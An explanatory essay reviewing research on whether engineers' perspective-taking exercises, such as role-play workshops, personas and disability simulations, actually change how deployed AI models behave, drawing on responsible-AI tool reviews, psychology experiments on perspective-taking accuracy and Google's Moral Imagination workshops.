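# Do perspective-taking exercises by engineers change what AI models do?

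## The exercises and how to tell whether they work

Perspective-taking means imagining how a situation looks to someone else, without asking them. Before releasing a product, technology companies have their engineers and designers spend an hour or a day imagining the people who will use it or be affected when others do. They hope that an engineer who has imagined a frightened patient typing questions at three in the morning will build the system differently.

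Whether these exercises change what AI models do is unsettled. Few people doubt that a good workshop can hold participants' attention and leave them thinking. But people outside the workshop depend on the system's released behaviour, meaning what it does for its users once it is in service, and many people and decisions come between the workshop and that behaviour.

Perspective-taking differs from perspective-getting, which means finding out how a situation looks to someone by asking or observing them. Interviewing users is perspective-getting, while acting out the interview among team members is perspective-taking. Companies often do both in the same month, so if the product improves, it is hard to tell whether the exercise helped or the improvement came entirely from the interviews.

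### The main exercises

In a role-play workshop, a facilitator gives a team a scenario about its own product and asks the members to argue from the positions of the people it affects. These workshops usually aim to change the team's habits and its sense of what it is responsible for. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) says that Google's Moral Imagination workshops try to move engineering teams from an exclusive focus on technical excellence towards a wider sense of responsibility.

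A persona is a description of a fictional user whose viewpoint a team adopts when judging a design. The team might ask, "Would Marta, 71, understand this screen?" This should change an interface's wording, default settings and built-in assumptions. Ethics training and reminders include courses, codes of conduct, checklists and prompts that appear just before someone commits a decision. They are aimed at the individual engineer, who should notice a problem while it is still easy to fix.

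Mixed test teams are used at a later stage, usually before release. Companies recruit people of different backgrounds and professions for red-teaming, the deliberate search for harmful or faulty behaviour. The exercise should change which failures testers find. It also overlaps with perspective-getting, because a tester who belongs to the affected group does not have to imagine much.

Researchers classify most of these exercises as responsible AI tools, a category that includes any checklist, workshop guide, game, template or software meant to help developers notice and deal with ethical problems. This is inconvenient for anyone studying perspective-taking, because a single review may cover both a role-play game and a statistics package, but most of the general evidence comes from such reviews.

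### What sets a model's behaviour

An engineer who changes their mind about how a language model should behave can't just edit a line of code, as they could with ordinary software, because the model learns from data instead of following hand-written instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the development of a model into stages, each with its own people and methods.

Developers first collect and filter a huge body of text. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers show it examples of good responses, reward outputs that human raters prefer, and use automatic checks where an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics. They then build the model into a system with a chat interface, web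 access and filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains the model GPT-5. Once the system is in use, developers monitor its performance and update it.

Several of these stages use written rules. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the rules rank. Some are hard limits that nobody outside the company can override. Many more are defaults, which businesses that build on the model can change through instructions and users can change by asking. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its equivalent a constitution. Anthropic has described how Claude uses the text to produce practice conversations, responses that fit the stated values, and rankings of possible responses, all of which the company can use to train later versions.

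A written rule states only how a model is meant to behave. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Training may lag behind changes to the text, it can accidentally teach contrary behaviour, and it can never cover every situation that arises in real use. A model may also produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then act differently in new situations. Anthropic likewise warns readers of its constitution to expect a gap between intention and reality.

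An exercise for engineers can therefore matter only if it changes the training data, the examples and ratings used in post-training, the written rules, a deploying business's instructions, the filters, the product around the model, or the decision to release. If it changes none of these, users get the same system, however much the exercise moved the engineers. Engineers can sometimes initiate such changes. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, for example, though a broad group from across the company must approve it.

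### One worry, followed to release

An invented example shows how many steps separate an exercise from a change in what a model does. A team that builds a general-purpose chatbot holds a half-day workshop. One engineer, playing a fifteen-year-old who has just changed schools, says in character that the chatbot is always awake and never bored, so there is no reason to talk to anyone in class. Everyone agrees that this is a real worry.

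Somebody had to think of teenagers and be willing to raise the worry in front of a manager, which was never certain. Several more things have to happen before it can change how the chatbot responds to an actual teenager. Someone has to record it as a requirement with an owner: when a young user describes the chatbot as an only friend, it should stay warm and encourage contact with people offline. The staff who maintain the written rules or the post-training data, who were probably not at the workshop, must then change a rule or add training examples. Someone must write a test of whether the retrained model meets the requirement, perhaps a few hundred simulated conversations with a scoring guide. Finally, the company must be prepared to delay the release if the model scores badly.

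Suppose each of these five steps has a 60% chance of happening, given that the one before it did. The chance that all five happen is 0.6 multiplied by itself five times:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.078, or about 8%.

The 60% is illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates. The calculation is meant only to show how the steps combine. A better workshop improves only the first step, so even if it raised the worry every time, the total would rise from 8% to no more than 13%. If any step has a rate of zero, the total is zero.

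The calculation can also be too pessimistic. If half of all companies manage each step 90% of the time and the other half only 30%, the average per step is still 60%, but the worry now gets through in about 30% of cases overall, nearly all of them at the well-run companies. The same exercise could therefore be close to useless at one company and worth having at another, and an average of the two wouldn't be accurate for either.

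A worry about teenagers can evidently change both a company's rules for its models and its product. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced written principles for users aged 13 to 17, which include encouraging offline relationships. It also covered parental controls, break reminders during long sessions, and the early rollout of a model that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor. But OpenAI credits developmental science and outside experts, including the American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft, and this is closer to perspective-getting than to imagining. The company also presents the principles as intended behaviour and gives no figures for how its models treated teenagers before and after.

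### Five levels of evidence

An exercise can "work" in very different senses, so it helps to sort the evidence by how close it comes to the user.

| Level | What researchers measure | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Satisfaction | Whether participants liked the exercise and found it easy | The engineers rate the workshop highly |
| 2. Awareness | Whether they notice more problems, or regard them as their own | A month later they still name isolation among teenagers as a risk |
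| 3. Decisions on paper | What they choose or write in a hypothetical case | Given a mock design, they add a safeguard for minors |
| 4. Artefacts | Changes in things a team produces, such as code, an interface, a requirements document or a trained model | The written rules and the training conversations change |
| 5. Released behaviour | What the system does for its users | The chatbot in service more often points teenagers towards other people |

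Success at one level does not carry over to the next. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), where RAI means responsible AI, reports an experiment in which some practitioners read striking stories of AI harms and a comparison group read baseline ones. Those who read the striking stories reflected on them more. In a later task about possible harms, members of the comparison group often left the section blank or typed something perfunctory. The groups therefore differed at the second and third levels. Participants' follow-up reports were more mixed, and none of the following four describes a changed product. One participant had held several discussions with colleagues. Another had passed the main insights to the company's responsible AI team but had not yet acted on plans to use them. A third had a vague intention to use AI more responsibly, and a fourth admitted to having changed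 nothing.

The same gap appears across the industry. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies involving industry practitioners in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* and found a clear rise in awareness. In one of those studies, a researcher returned in 2023 to 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lack the expertise or training to do responsible AI work well, and more than 120 report that companies give this work lower priority than other development. The rise in awareness can't be credited to workshops alone, because Deng and colleagues trace much of it to company policy, public debate and regulation such as Europe's data protection law.

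Even evidence at the fifth level would not by itself show that a workshop caused the change. If a chatbot began to treat teenagers better in the months after a workshop, the cause might be a new base model, a lawsuit or a change in the law. Attributing the improvement to the workshop would require a comparison, for instance between teams that held it and similar teams that did not.

### Usability and effectiveness

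In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) reviewed published evaluations to see how toolmakers test their tools. They listed 243 tools in late 2022, excluded 98 that were unavailable, too abstract to use directly or otherwise outside their definition, and chose 27 of the remaining 145 for variety. These 27 tools, described in 37 publications, included ten software toolkits, six templates for documenting data or models, and five workshop guides, the type closest to perspective-taking exercises. Because the researchers chose the tools for variety, the proportions in this sample cannot be generalized to the whole field.

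Berman and colleagues define a tool's effectiveness as the extent to which using it causes the intended outcome in a given context, and its usability as how easily a particular group can use it. They distinguish both from efficacy, which is whether a tool can produce its result under ideal conditions. A workshop that gets volunteers to list more harms in a quiet room with a skilled facilitator has shown a kind of efficacy, but to be effective it would have to change what a product team with a deadline ships.

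Nearly all the evaluations concerned usability. Only four of the 37 publications discussed effectiveness directly, and three of those were about workshop guides. One examined a guide's "initial effectiveness" in a classroom, another did so over a series of pilot workshops, and the third described a guide's effectiveness in terms of helping people explore ethical considerations, which is awareness on the scale above. The most common methods in the sample were workshops, worked examples and follow-up surveys. The tally has no category for comparisons between products built with a tool and products built without it.

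This is partly a matter of habit. The tools grew out of human-computer interaction, a field where researchers have long complained that they need a usability study, however flawed, to get published. It also reflects what the designers wanted. They expected busy users, so they asked whether a tool fitted the existing workflow and needed little or no extra code. Berman and colleagues point out that this sits awkwardly with the premise of responsible AI tools, which is that the existing way of working is not good enough. A tool may fit easily into a workflow because it changes nothing about how people work.

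Laboratory studies also remove obstacles that matter in practice. Evaluators tended to study one person using one tool on a public dataset, often about criminal reoffending or credit. One study asked participants to imagine that they made the decisions for their team, but in a company the engineer who is worried seldom decides on the release. The assumption is a sensible way to keep an experiment manageable, but it sets several of the later steps in the teenage example to 100%.

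Another difficulty is that the people who evaluate a tool are often the people who built it, and they have little money and little access to other firms. Even with access, they would have no agreed measure of success. They could easily count how many participants finished a task, but deciding what counts as a fairer or kinder product, and who gets to decide, is a separate research problem.

Berman and colleagues recommend that evaluators write down a theory of change, a sequence of causal statements linking the use of a tool to its goal, and test each link where they can. Their example is a template for documenting datasets. The theory is that if people who create a dataset record its relevant features, and other practitioners read that record before choosing a dataset, then those practitioners will use datasets only for suitable tasks. Either condition can fail without the other. The chain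 from the workshop to the teenager is also a theory of change, and most published evaluations test only its first link.

Randomized laboratory experiments can test the links between cause and effect more clearly than following real teams for a year, when dozens of other things change at once, but the laboratory situation is artificial. Recruitment can also bias the results. People who volunteer for ethics research tend to care about ethics already, so a tool will look better with them than with colleagues who were required to attend. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that participation in the Google workshops was voluntary and that there were no formal outcome measures.

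The review covers only public documents in English, and companies may have run evaluations that they never published. Its finding is therefore that public evidence is missing, which does not show that the exercises have no effect.

### What later reviews add

A year later, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) did a larger count in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*. Of the 226 tools they assembled, 36.3%, or about 82, showed any sign that their makers had checked usability or effectiveness. Even a hypothetical case study counted, so the share with published evidence that they actually work can only be smaller. Kuehnert and colleagues worry that unvalidated tools create a false sense of assurance, which would make an ineffective exercise worse than none.

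They also found that most tools serve designers and developers working on data and models, while comparatively few serve company leaders or the deployment stage. So in the teenage example, the last step, where somebody with authority holds up a release, has the least support. In *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, Mim (2025) counted 62 open-source fairness projects and found only 20 actively maintained.

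Deng and colleagues, whose review covers material up to August 2025, are more positive about uptake. In studies since 2023, practitioners increasingly say that they use toolkits and checklists in their daily work and adapt them to their own products, whereas earlier interviewees had often never heard of them. But the methods behind these studies could hardly show whether the tools have any effect. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied on interviews, 28 on surveys and 26 on workshops. Three observed people at work through contextual inquiry, and two ran controlled experiments. The search excluded experiments on software engineers outside AI, so two is not the total for the whole profession. Most of the studies also concern older predictive systems, such as models that score loan applications. Deng and colleagues consider it unclear whether the findings carry over to generative AI, and they name companies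 such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as places that still need study. The newer reviews therefore show more clearly that evidence on language models is missing, but they add little of it.

### When an exercise is a ritual

Here, a ritual is an exercise that a company repeats whether or not it changes the product. The word is easy to use loosely, so calling an exercise a ritual should depend on a test that a company could fail.

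To check whether the exercise works, a team can list the concerns participants raised the last ten times it was run. Ten is arbitrary, but one is too few, because any single session may find nothing worth changing. For each concern, the team can look for a change in something that reaches users or can stop a release, such as a rule, a set of training examples, a filter, a piece of the interface, or a test with a pass mark. Minutes, slides and the exercise's own report do not count, since the exercise produces them whether or not anything else changes. The team can then ask whoever made each change whether it was coming anyway. If every change was, or there were none, and the team keeps running the exercise in the same form, it is doing so out of habit.

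There are two fair objections to this test. First, a team might raise no useful concerns because its product has no serious problems. A company can check that by giving the team a design with a known flaw and seeing whether the team reports it and how far the complaint gets within the company. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that exercises may work slowly, by changing what an engineer notices when making many small choices over the following year, and no paper trail would record that. This could well be true, but people could say the same in defence of an exercise that did nothing. Only a comparison between similar teams, with and without the exercise, can separate the two cases. Until someone makes that comparison, the test can show at most that the exercise has no traceable effect.

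An exercise can become a ritual without anyone acting in bad faith. Practitioners themselves fear that their work is turning into a "check-the-box" exercise, which they blame on shortages of time and staff, according to Deng and colleagues. But a workshop that changes nothing in the product can still be useful to the company, so the company has a reason to keep holding it. Deng and colleagues use the term "symbolic compliance" for formal procedures that satisfy a regulator without materially changing practice or risk. They cite legal research showing that, after anti-discrimination law passed, American courts came to treat employers' procedures as evidence of diligence even where the underlying practice had stayed the same.

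## What imagining another person's view does to judgement

Even if a company acts on every concern raised in its workshops, those concerns may be wrong. An engineer who plays a lonely fifteen-year-old is guessing what such a person feels, and a team can easily build a safeguard on a bad guess. Psychologists have tested how well people make such guesses, mostly with students, couples and online volunteers.

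People often confuse three possible effects of imagining someone else's situation: caring more about that person, knowing more accurately what they think, and treating them differently. A designer can feel for blind users but still misjudge what they need and release the same screen as before.

Concern for the other person is the effect researchers find most easily, but it is hard to interpret. In many experiments, some participants imagine how a distressed stranger feels while others try to remain objective, and both groups then report their sympathy. McCullough (2019) points out in *Empathy* that a gap between the groups could mean that imagining raised sympathy above its usual level or that trying to be objective lowered it. Telling these apart requires a third group that gets no instructions. That group is also the right comparison for a workshop, since engineers who skip the workshop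 have not been told to remain objective.

### Twenty-five tests of accuracy

Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, ran 25 experiments on whether perspective-taking helps people know another person's mind. They initially presumed that it could. When 336 online participants each read about one of eight of the tests, about 68% also predicted that people who imagined the other's perspective would score higher, and only 16% predicted lower scores.

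The first fifteen experiments involved strangers. Participants named the emotion in photographs of faces, postures or eyes, or watched short videos and judged whether a smile was genuine or a speaker was lying. A control group received no special instructions, while the other group was told to put themselves in the person's shoes "as if you were that person". The second group took longer and reported more effort, so they evidently tried, but overall they scored slightly worse than the control group. Results varied between experiments, and in one of the smile experiments the second group did better.

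Photographs of strangers may give people too little information to imagine another person's view, so the next nine experiments used romantic partners or strangers who had just talked briefly. Participants predicted how much the other person would like films, jokes, art or everyday activities such as bowling and doing the dishes, or how much the other person would agree with various opinions. Participants who imagined the other person's view were less accurate than the control group on one measure and did not reliably differ from it on two others.

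One of these nine resembles a company workshop. Business students played either a manager hoping for promotion or a senior partner who had doubts. After a twenty-minute appraisal, they estimated what the other thought. Telling them to adopt the other's perspective did not reliably improve any of the four estimates.

Pooling all 25 experiments, Eyal and colleagues found that imagining another person's view slightly reduced accuracy (d = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.32 to −0.13). Here d is the difference between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical participant who imagined the other person's view did about as well as someone at the 41st percentile of the control group. Eyal and colleagues do not have a clear explanation for this loss. More importantly, they found no benefit in the many places where they looked for and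 expected one.

### Imagining a partner compared with asking

The final experiment compared perspective-taking with perspective-getting in 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One member of each couple predicted how the other would rate 20 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used whatever method they liked. Others first spent about five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner. The rest spent about five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements, then made their predictions in a separate place.

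| What the predictor did first | Exact matches out of 20 | Matches they thought they had | Confidence, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any method | 4.9 | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 | 7.1 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.4 | 14.5 | 7.0 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Asked about every statement | 8.6 | 14.8 | 7.6 |

The drop from 4.9 matches to 4.0 could be due to chance. But the average distance between prediction and answer is a finer measure, and on it the imaginers did reliably worse than the control group (1.71 points against 1.46). The average for those who asked about everything was only 0.88 points.

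The confidence figures are more troubling for a product team, because they mean an engineer can't tell from feeling certain whether role-play has taught them anything about users. Asking nearly doubled the number of matches, but confidence did not differ reliably between the groups. Participants in every group thought they had done far better than they had. The abstract of *Perspective Mistaking* describes perspective-taking as "occasionally increasing confidence", but across all the experiments it had no reliable effect on confidence in either direction.

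The comparison has limits, because people who asked had in effect heard the answers to the test, although they still had to turn a spoken opinion into a number. They had an advantage on the statements they had discussed, but did no better than the control group on the rest, because the statements had been chosen to be unrelated to one another. Interviewing teenagers about homework does not by itself tell a team how they feel about loneliness. Interviews also depend on people knowing what they think and being willing to say it honestly.

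A more serious limit on applying these results to engineers is that the control group was already trying to work out what somebody else thought, because that was the task. An engineer adjusting a default setting may not be thinking about any user at all. Eyal and colleagues allow that perspective-taking could prompt people to use accurate knowledge they already have but would otherwise overlook. Their experiments did not test this possibility, which is probably the best argument for the exercises.

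### Why people stay close to their own view

Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) propose in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* that people guess another person's view by starting from their own, which comes to mind first. People then adjust it in small steps, checking after each whether the result seems plausible for the other person, and stop at the first answer that does. They usually stop too early, so their guess stays too close to their own view.

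In the first of five experiments, 70 students read stories about a man called Tom and heard messages he had left on an answering machine. In one message, Tom told a friend that a comedian was hilarious. Half the students had read that Tom loved the show. The other half had read that he hated it, which made the same recording sound sarcastic. On a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic), students judging what Tom meant averaged −0.52 after happy stories and 0.61 after unhappy ones, a gap of 1.13.

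Other students had to say how the friend, who knew nothing of Tom's evening, would take the message. The friend would hear the same words either way, so the gap should have been zero, but it was 0.61. The students had corrected for only about half of the effect of their private knowledge.

The other experiments tested the steps. Participants were slower to say that someone else would see something differently than to say that they would see it the same way. Time pressure made their judgements more self-centred, and rewards for accuracy made them less so. Product teams often work under time pressure, and few engineers are paid for predicting users correctly.

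Epley and colleagues expect people to rely less on their own view when the other person belongs to a very different group, since that view may then seem irrelevant, or when a stereotype comes easily to mind. A thirty-year-old programmer will probably project too much of their own view onto another programmer, but may rely on a stereotype when imagining an elderly farmer in another country. Moving away from one's own view helps only if whatever replaces it is more accurate. Eyal and colleagues cite an older study of married couples, who would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately by assuming that their spouse agreed with them about everything.

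Hattula, Herzog and colleagues (2015), in *Managerial Empathy Facilitates Egocentric Predictions of Consumer Preferences*, found that managers who took the consumer's perspective relied more on their own preferences when predicting what consumers wanted. In an account for Imperial College London, Hattula describes four experiments on decisions about product development, pricing and communication. The likely reason is that managers are consumers too, so when asked to think like one, they draw on their own preferences.

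This seems to conflict with Eyal and colleagues' finding that perspective-taking reduced self-centred errors in a puzzle about where a girl would look for her violin. But participants in the puzzle knew exactly what the girl did and did not know, whereas the managers had to supply the consumer's tastes themselves, as an engineer does with an invented user. Eyal and colleagues also found no reliable reduction in projection when people predicted preferences and opinions.

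Feedback can help. The experiments in *Lifting the curse of knowing* (2021) extended the answering-machine design by letting participants find out how listeners had interpreted the messages. Afterwards, participants were less likely to assume other listeners would hear the sarcasm. A role-play among colleagues provides no such feedback unless somebody brings in a real user's answer.

### Simulating a disability

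Some exercises replace imagination with physical experience, such as crossing a campus in a wheelchair or trying to find a door while blindfolded. These exercises are more vivid than a written persona, and their vividness is part of the problem.

Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb (2017), in *Crip For A Day*, measured students before and after disability simulations. In the first experiment, 60 students were randomly assigned to simulate dyslexia, a hearing impairment or a mobility impairment. In the second, 50 students each simulated low vision, hearing impairment and dyslexia. Both groups felt warmer towards disabled people afterwards, but more confused, embarrassed and helpless. Their attitudes about interacting with disabled people did not improve. In the second experiment, students expressed more pity and more discomfort about such interactions, and judged themselves less competent.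 They were also no more willing than before to interview disabled students for an accessibility project, the measure closest to useful behaviour.

In *Stumbling in Their Shoes* (Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven, 2015), participants who simulated blindness rated blind people as less capable of work and independent living than did participants who simulated no impairment or only watched someone else do so. They also expected to adapt more slowly if they became blind themselves.

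The mistake is understandable, because ten minutes in a blindfold shows what the first ten minutes of blindness might be like, not what blindness is like for someone who has had twenty years to learn to live with it. A design team that relies on the blindfold exercise may build a product that does too much for blind users and gives them too little control. According to CU Boulder, where Silverman did the research, Silverman thought a better exercise would teach good strategies for adapting to blindness.

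The wider evidence is less negative, though not encouraging. Ma and Mak (2022), in *Meta-analysis of studies on the impact of mobility disability simulation programs*, pooled 12 articles, most of which tested wheelchair exercises, with roughly 1,076 participants in total. Immediately after the exercises, participants' stereotypes had not changed on average (d = −0.01). Their ideas about social inclusion improved a little. The effect on their readiness to act, for instance by volunteering, was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

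Two larger effects, a sharp rise in distress and a fall in stereotypes at a later follow-up, are each based on only two articles. Stereotypes got worse in two studies of programmes lasting an hour or less, but Ma and Mak found no statistically significant difference between shorter and longer programmes. Only four of the 12 articles used random assignment with a control group.

### Where perspective-taking helps

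The best-known evidence in favour of perspective-taking concerns prejudice. *Perspective-Taking* (Galinsky and Moskowitz, 2000) reported three experiments in which it reduced bias, including one where participants stereotyped elderly people less and saw more overlap between the elderly and themselves. The effect appeared in both automatic and deliberate reactions. An article from the Kellogg School of Management (2011) describes five later experiments on race, which examined behaviour as well as attitudes. In one exercise, participants wrote about a day in the life of a young black man. Eyal and colleagues cite this work as evidence that perspective-taking reduces prejudice.

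These effects are valuable in themselves, but less prejudice does not guarantee better predictions. A designer who stops thinking of Marta, 71, as old may treat her with more respect but forget that she may want larger type.

Later attempts to get the same benefit have had mixed results. In *Perspective-taking increases emotionality and empathy but does not reduce harmful biases*, Cupo, Mithlo and colleagues (2020) asked people to take the perspective of a Native American in a photograph, with 120 participants in a laboratory and 75 in a museum. Emotion and empathy rose, but bias did not fall. The researchers suspect that the method works poorly for viewers with entrenched cultural biases, because these viewers have only their existing ideas to draw on. The disability results are consistent with this. A team can't count on getting the original effect with any given group of users, although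 these results don't show that the effect was spurious.

Imagining another person's view can also make people behave worse. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* (Caruso, Epley and Bazerman, 2006) found that considering other group members' views made people less self-centred in judging what was fair. In competitive settings, however, it could lead them to expect selfishness from the others and behave more selfishly in response. An engineer who imagines users mainly as people trying to trick the system might similarly add restrictions that inconvenience ordinary users.

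*When Empathic Managers Become Consumers* cites 1999 work by Dahl, Chattopadhyay and Gorn for the view that imagining themselves as consumers helps managers understand what consumers want. Its experiments with marketing managers found the reverse. But they measured predictions of preferences, and a product's design can improve for other reasons, such as someone remembering a group of users whom everyone else had forgotten.

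### What software developers report

Research on empathy among software developers has grown recently, and its conclusions are more favourable. Grundy (2025), in *The Role of Empathy in Software Engineering*, used interviews with 22 developers and stakeholders to build a theory of when empathy arises in software work and what effects it has. *Manifestations of Empathy in Software Engineering* (2025) used interviews and an open-ended survey to study how practitioners understand empathy. *EmpathiSEr* (2025) offers scales for measuring empathy towards colleagues and users.

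These studies measure perceptions and self-reports, and do not compare the software of more and less empathetic teams. *EmpathiSEr* nevertheless summarises the earlier interview research as having demonstrated that empathy "enhances software quality". Twenty-two interviews can show that developers believe this, and perhaps why, but showing that it is true would require measuring the software, such as by counting how many users completed a task or how many complaints they made.

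Self-reports are an especially weak substitute for testing how accurately people understand others. *How Well Can We Assess Our Ability to Understand Others' Feelings?* notes that many studies treat people's own reports of perspective-taking as a sign of ability, although people who often try to take another's perspective may not do so accurately. In the experiment with couples, confidence had almost no relation to accuracy. A developer who scores highly on an empathy scale may be kinder to work with but still misjudge users.

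### An engineer and an unfamiliar user

These findings suggest that having an engineer play the fifteen-year-old will do more to make the team consider teenagers than to reveal what teenagers think. If nobody on the team had considered young users, half a day of pretending to be one may well prompt someone to raise the subject. No experiment described so far has tested this with engineers, but it fits the evidence, since the worry about isolation draws on things most adults already know.

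The engineer is likely to get the details wrong. They will probably start from their own memory of being fifteen, adjust it for phones and chatbots, and stop once the character sounds believable to their colleagues, who are also adults. They may guess that a lonely teenager wants to hear about school clubs, when a real one might take the suggestion as a brush-off. For a user further from their own experience, they may rely on a stereotype instead of memory. Personas like those in GenderMag, a method for finding features that serve some genders worse than others, are meant to replace such guesses with facts. Developers can also collect ratings of a model's answers from the public.

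A company could check this with a small experiment. Before the workshop, it could ask a group of teenagers how they would feel about 20 possible replies from the chatbot. One set of engineers would do the role-play, a second would spend the same time talking to other teenagers, and a third would do their usual work. All three sets would then predict the surveyed teenagers' answers. On the present evidence, the second set should do best, mainly on the subjects they discussed, and the role-players should do no better than the third set.

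## Role-play workshops with engineering teams

If role-play helps mainly by reminding engineers of people they had overlooked, its value depends on what the team does with the reminder. Google's Moral Imagination programme is a useful case because its designers want every workshop to end in written commitments and have published a detailed account of how workshops go wrong. They define moral imagination as noticing that one's own view of a decision is limited, then imagining other views that reveal new options or considerations.

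### Inside a Moral Imagination workshop

Teams volunteer for the workshops, usually through a team lead, product manager or other member. A facilitator asks that person what the team is building, how its members work together and what they want from the workshop. The facilitators use the answers to write a scenario for the team. In interviews by Lange and colleagues, a well-tailored scenario stood out as the factor that contributed most to a workshop's success. The workshop takes one or two days. The facilitators recommend groups of 8 to 16 people, because groups of 20 or more sometimes made shallower commitments.

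The scenario is a story about the team's technology in the future, when its ethical problems have become hard to ignore. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier version of the workshop in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*. In that version, the story jumped five or ten years ahead and ended on a cliffhanger, and participants then argued against each other in small groups. In the current version, facilitators give them roles as users, affected communities, regulators or adversaries, and ask them how the technology looks from each position.

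*Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (Keeling, Lange and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete sample role-play. It is set in 2034, when a Dublin company has learned to steer rain clouds towards Dryland, a country ruined by drought. Six weeks after the launch, the rain has washed away some of Dryland's topsoil, and farmers in neighbouring Beeland are losing their honeybees and part of their harvest. Participants prepare statements for a mock public hearing as Beeland's farmers, environmental activists, journalists, the company's engineers or a United Nations spokesperson. Afterwards the facilitator asks what mattered most to each party, where their interests conflicted and what each should do next.

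The role descriptions supply much of what the players will say. Anyone playing the farmers reads that they might stress the damage to farming and press politicians for a remedy. Players are therefore partly rehearsing what the scenario's writers think farmers would say, and they bring any mistakes the writers made into the hearing. Keeling and colleagues partly allow for this. They suggest that moderators ask whether players did their characters justice, and one of their stated aims is for participants to see the value of seeking information from many kinds of people. This uses perspective-taking to encourage perspective-getting, which seems sensible because people are bad at guessing what others think. Lange and colleagues do not report how often teams go on to ask anyone.

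After the role-play, facilitators ask the team to discuss which values are at stake, whose interests the work affects, what the team is responsible for and what it is unsure about. The team ends the workshop by writing Responsibility Objectives, which are commitments to carry out a particular investigation, change a design or set up a review. Facilitators want teams to copy these into documents they already use, such as their objectives and key results (their goals and how they will measure them) or the product requirements document (what the product must do). Where possible, facilitators check later whether the team carried out its Responsibility Objectives.

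The argument for working with whole teams depends on how large technology companies make decisions. In 2023, Lange and colleagues described such companies as networks of largely independent teams that settle much of a design before an executive or a review board sees it. A course for individuals may leave one convinced engineer among unconvinced colleagues, and an ethics review often comes too late to change the basic idea. The argument is plausible for a product feature but less so for the behaviour of a large language model, which may depend on staff outside the workshop.

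### What more than 70 workshops left behind

Google's facilitators ran more than 70 workshops for about 1,000 participants between 2019 and 2025. Lange and colleagues analysed slides, scenarios, worksheets, draft objectives and the facilitators' notes. Lange also observed ten workshops and interviewed facilitators and some participants. The researchers closely studied a varied, well-documented subset of the workshops, noting when a discussion got going or broke down, then checked whether the same patterns appeared in the rest. They identified 24 failure modes, or ways a workshop loses the engineers' trust or attention.

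Some senior engineers thought the role-play was silly, and some junior ones disliked playing a part in front of colleagues. One willing participant was usually enough to get the others to join in.

Differences in rank were a harder problem. In one workshop, a senior manager used ethical considerations to justify decisions the team had already made, and posted his thoughts to the group chat while everyone else was meant to be reflecting alone. Junior members said little. The facilitators began collecting written answers before each discussion and inviting junior engineers to speak by name, and by the afternoon those engineers were challenging the manager's earlier points. In the teenage chatbot example, somebody had to be willing to raise a worry in front of a manager, and this workshop suggests that a good facilitator can help with that.

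Engineers also passed responsibility to others. They would discuss an ethical problem with interest, then call it a policy decision or say that the legal department would need to weigh in. Lange and colleagues count this as a failure and advise facilitators to steer the team back to what it can influence. That is good advice for a team that controls its product. But an engineer who builds a chatbot's interface and says that someone else decides how it answers teenagers may be right. In that case, the workshop needs participants who can make that decision.

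Teams tended to postpone the workshops when a deadline was close, unless one of their own members pointed out the possible consequences of an ethical failure. The workshops therefore probably took place when teams were under less pressure, and what facilitators saw may not hold when acting on a concern could delay a release.

Engineers listen more readily when facilitators present ethics as a way to improve the product, but a team that values ethics only for that benefit has little reason to ask whether it should build the product at all. The facilitators regarded this as a lasting tension, and Lange and colleagues think voluntary participation only partly eases it.

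The most important failure mode here is "isolation from practice," in which a workshop produces good insights that never enter the team's work. When teams wrote concrete Responsibility Objectives into their goals or requirements documents, they kept raising the issues in later project discussions. Workshops that ended in general discussion typically had little lasting effect.

This is the most useful observation in the account, but it doesn't show that the document kept teams paying attention. Lange and colleagues do not say how many workshops ended each way. A team that agrees to add an ethical commitment to its goals is probably keener, or under less pressure, than one that doesn't, so it might have kept paying attention without the document. The evidence also came from follow-up messages and check-ins, where a written objective gives people something to refer to. The facilitators would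 not have noticed an engineer who quietly made better choices after a general discussion.

Even taken at face value, sustained attention means only that people kept discussing the matter. An objective in a requirements document barely counts as a change to an artefact, the fourth of the five levels of evidence, because it is a commitment to change the product and affects users only if someone makes that change.

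One team was developing a feature for business customers when, shortly after its workshop, a corporate restructuring changed the project's scope. The objectives from the workshop no longer fitted the project, and the team eventually shelved them. But the facilitators had also encouraged the team to make a company-wide presentation and an internal website for discussion. The presentation interested neighbouring teams, and people kept discussing the ethics of that kind of product on the website.

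The workshop's effect was not resilient for the feature's users, because the commitments that could have changed the product disappeared. Lange and colleagues consider the effect resilient, but only awareness among staff survived. The case also shows a weakness in relying on planning documents, which companies rewrite whenever the plan changes.

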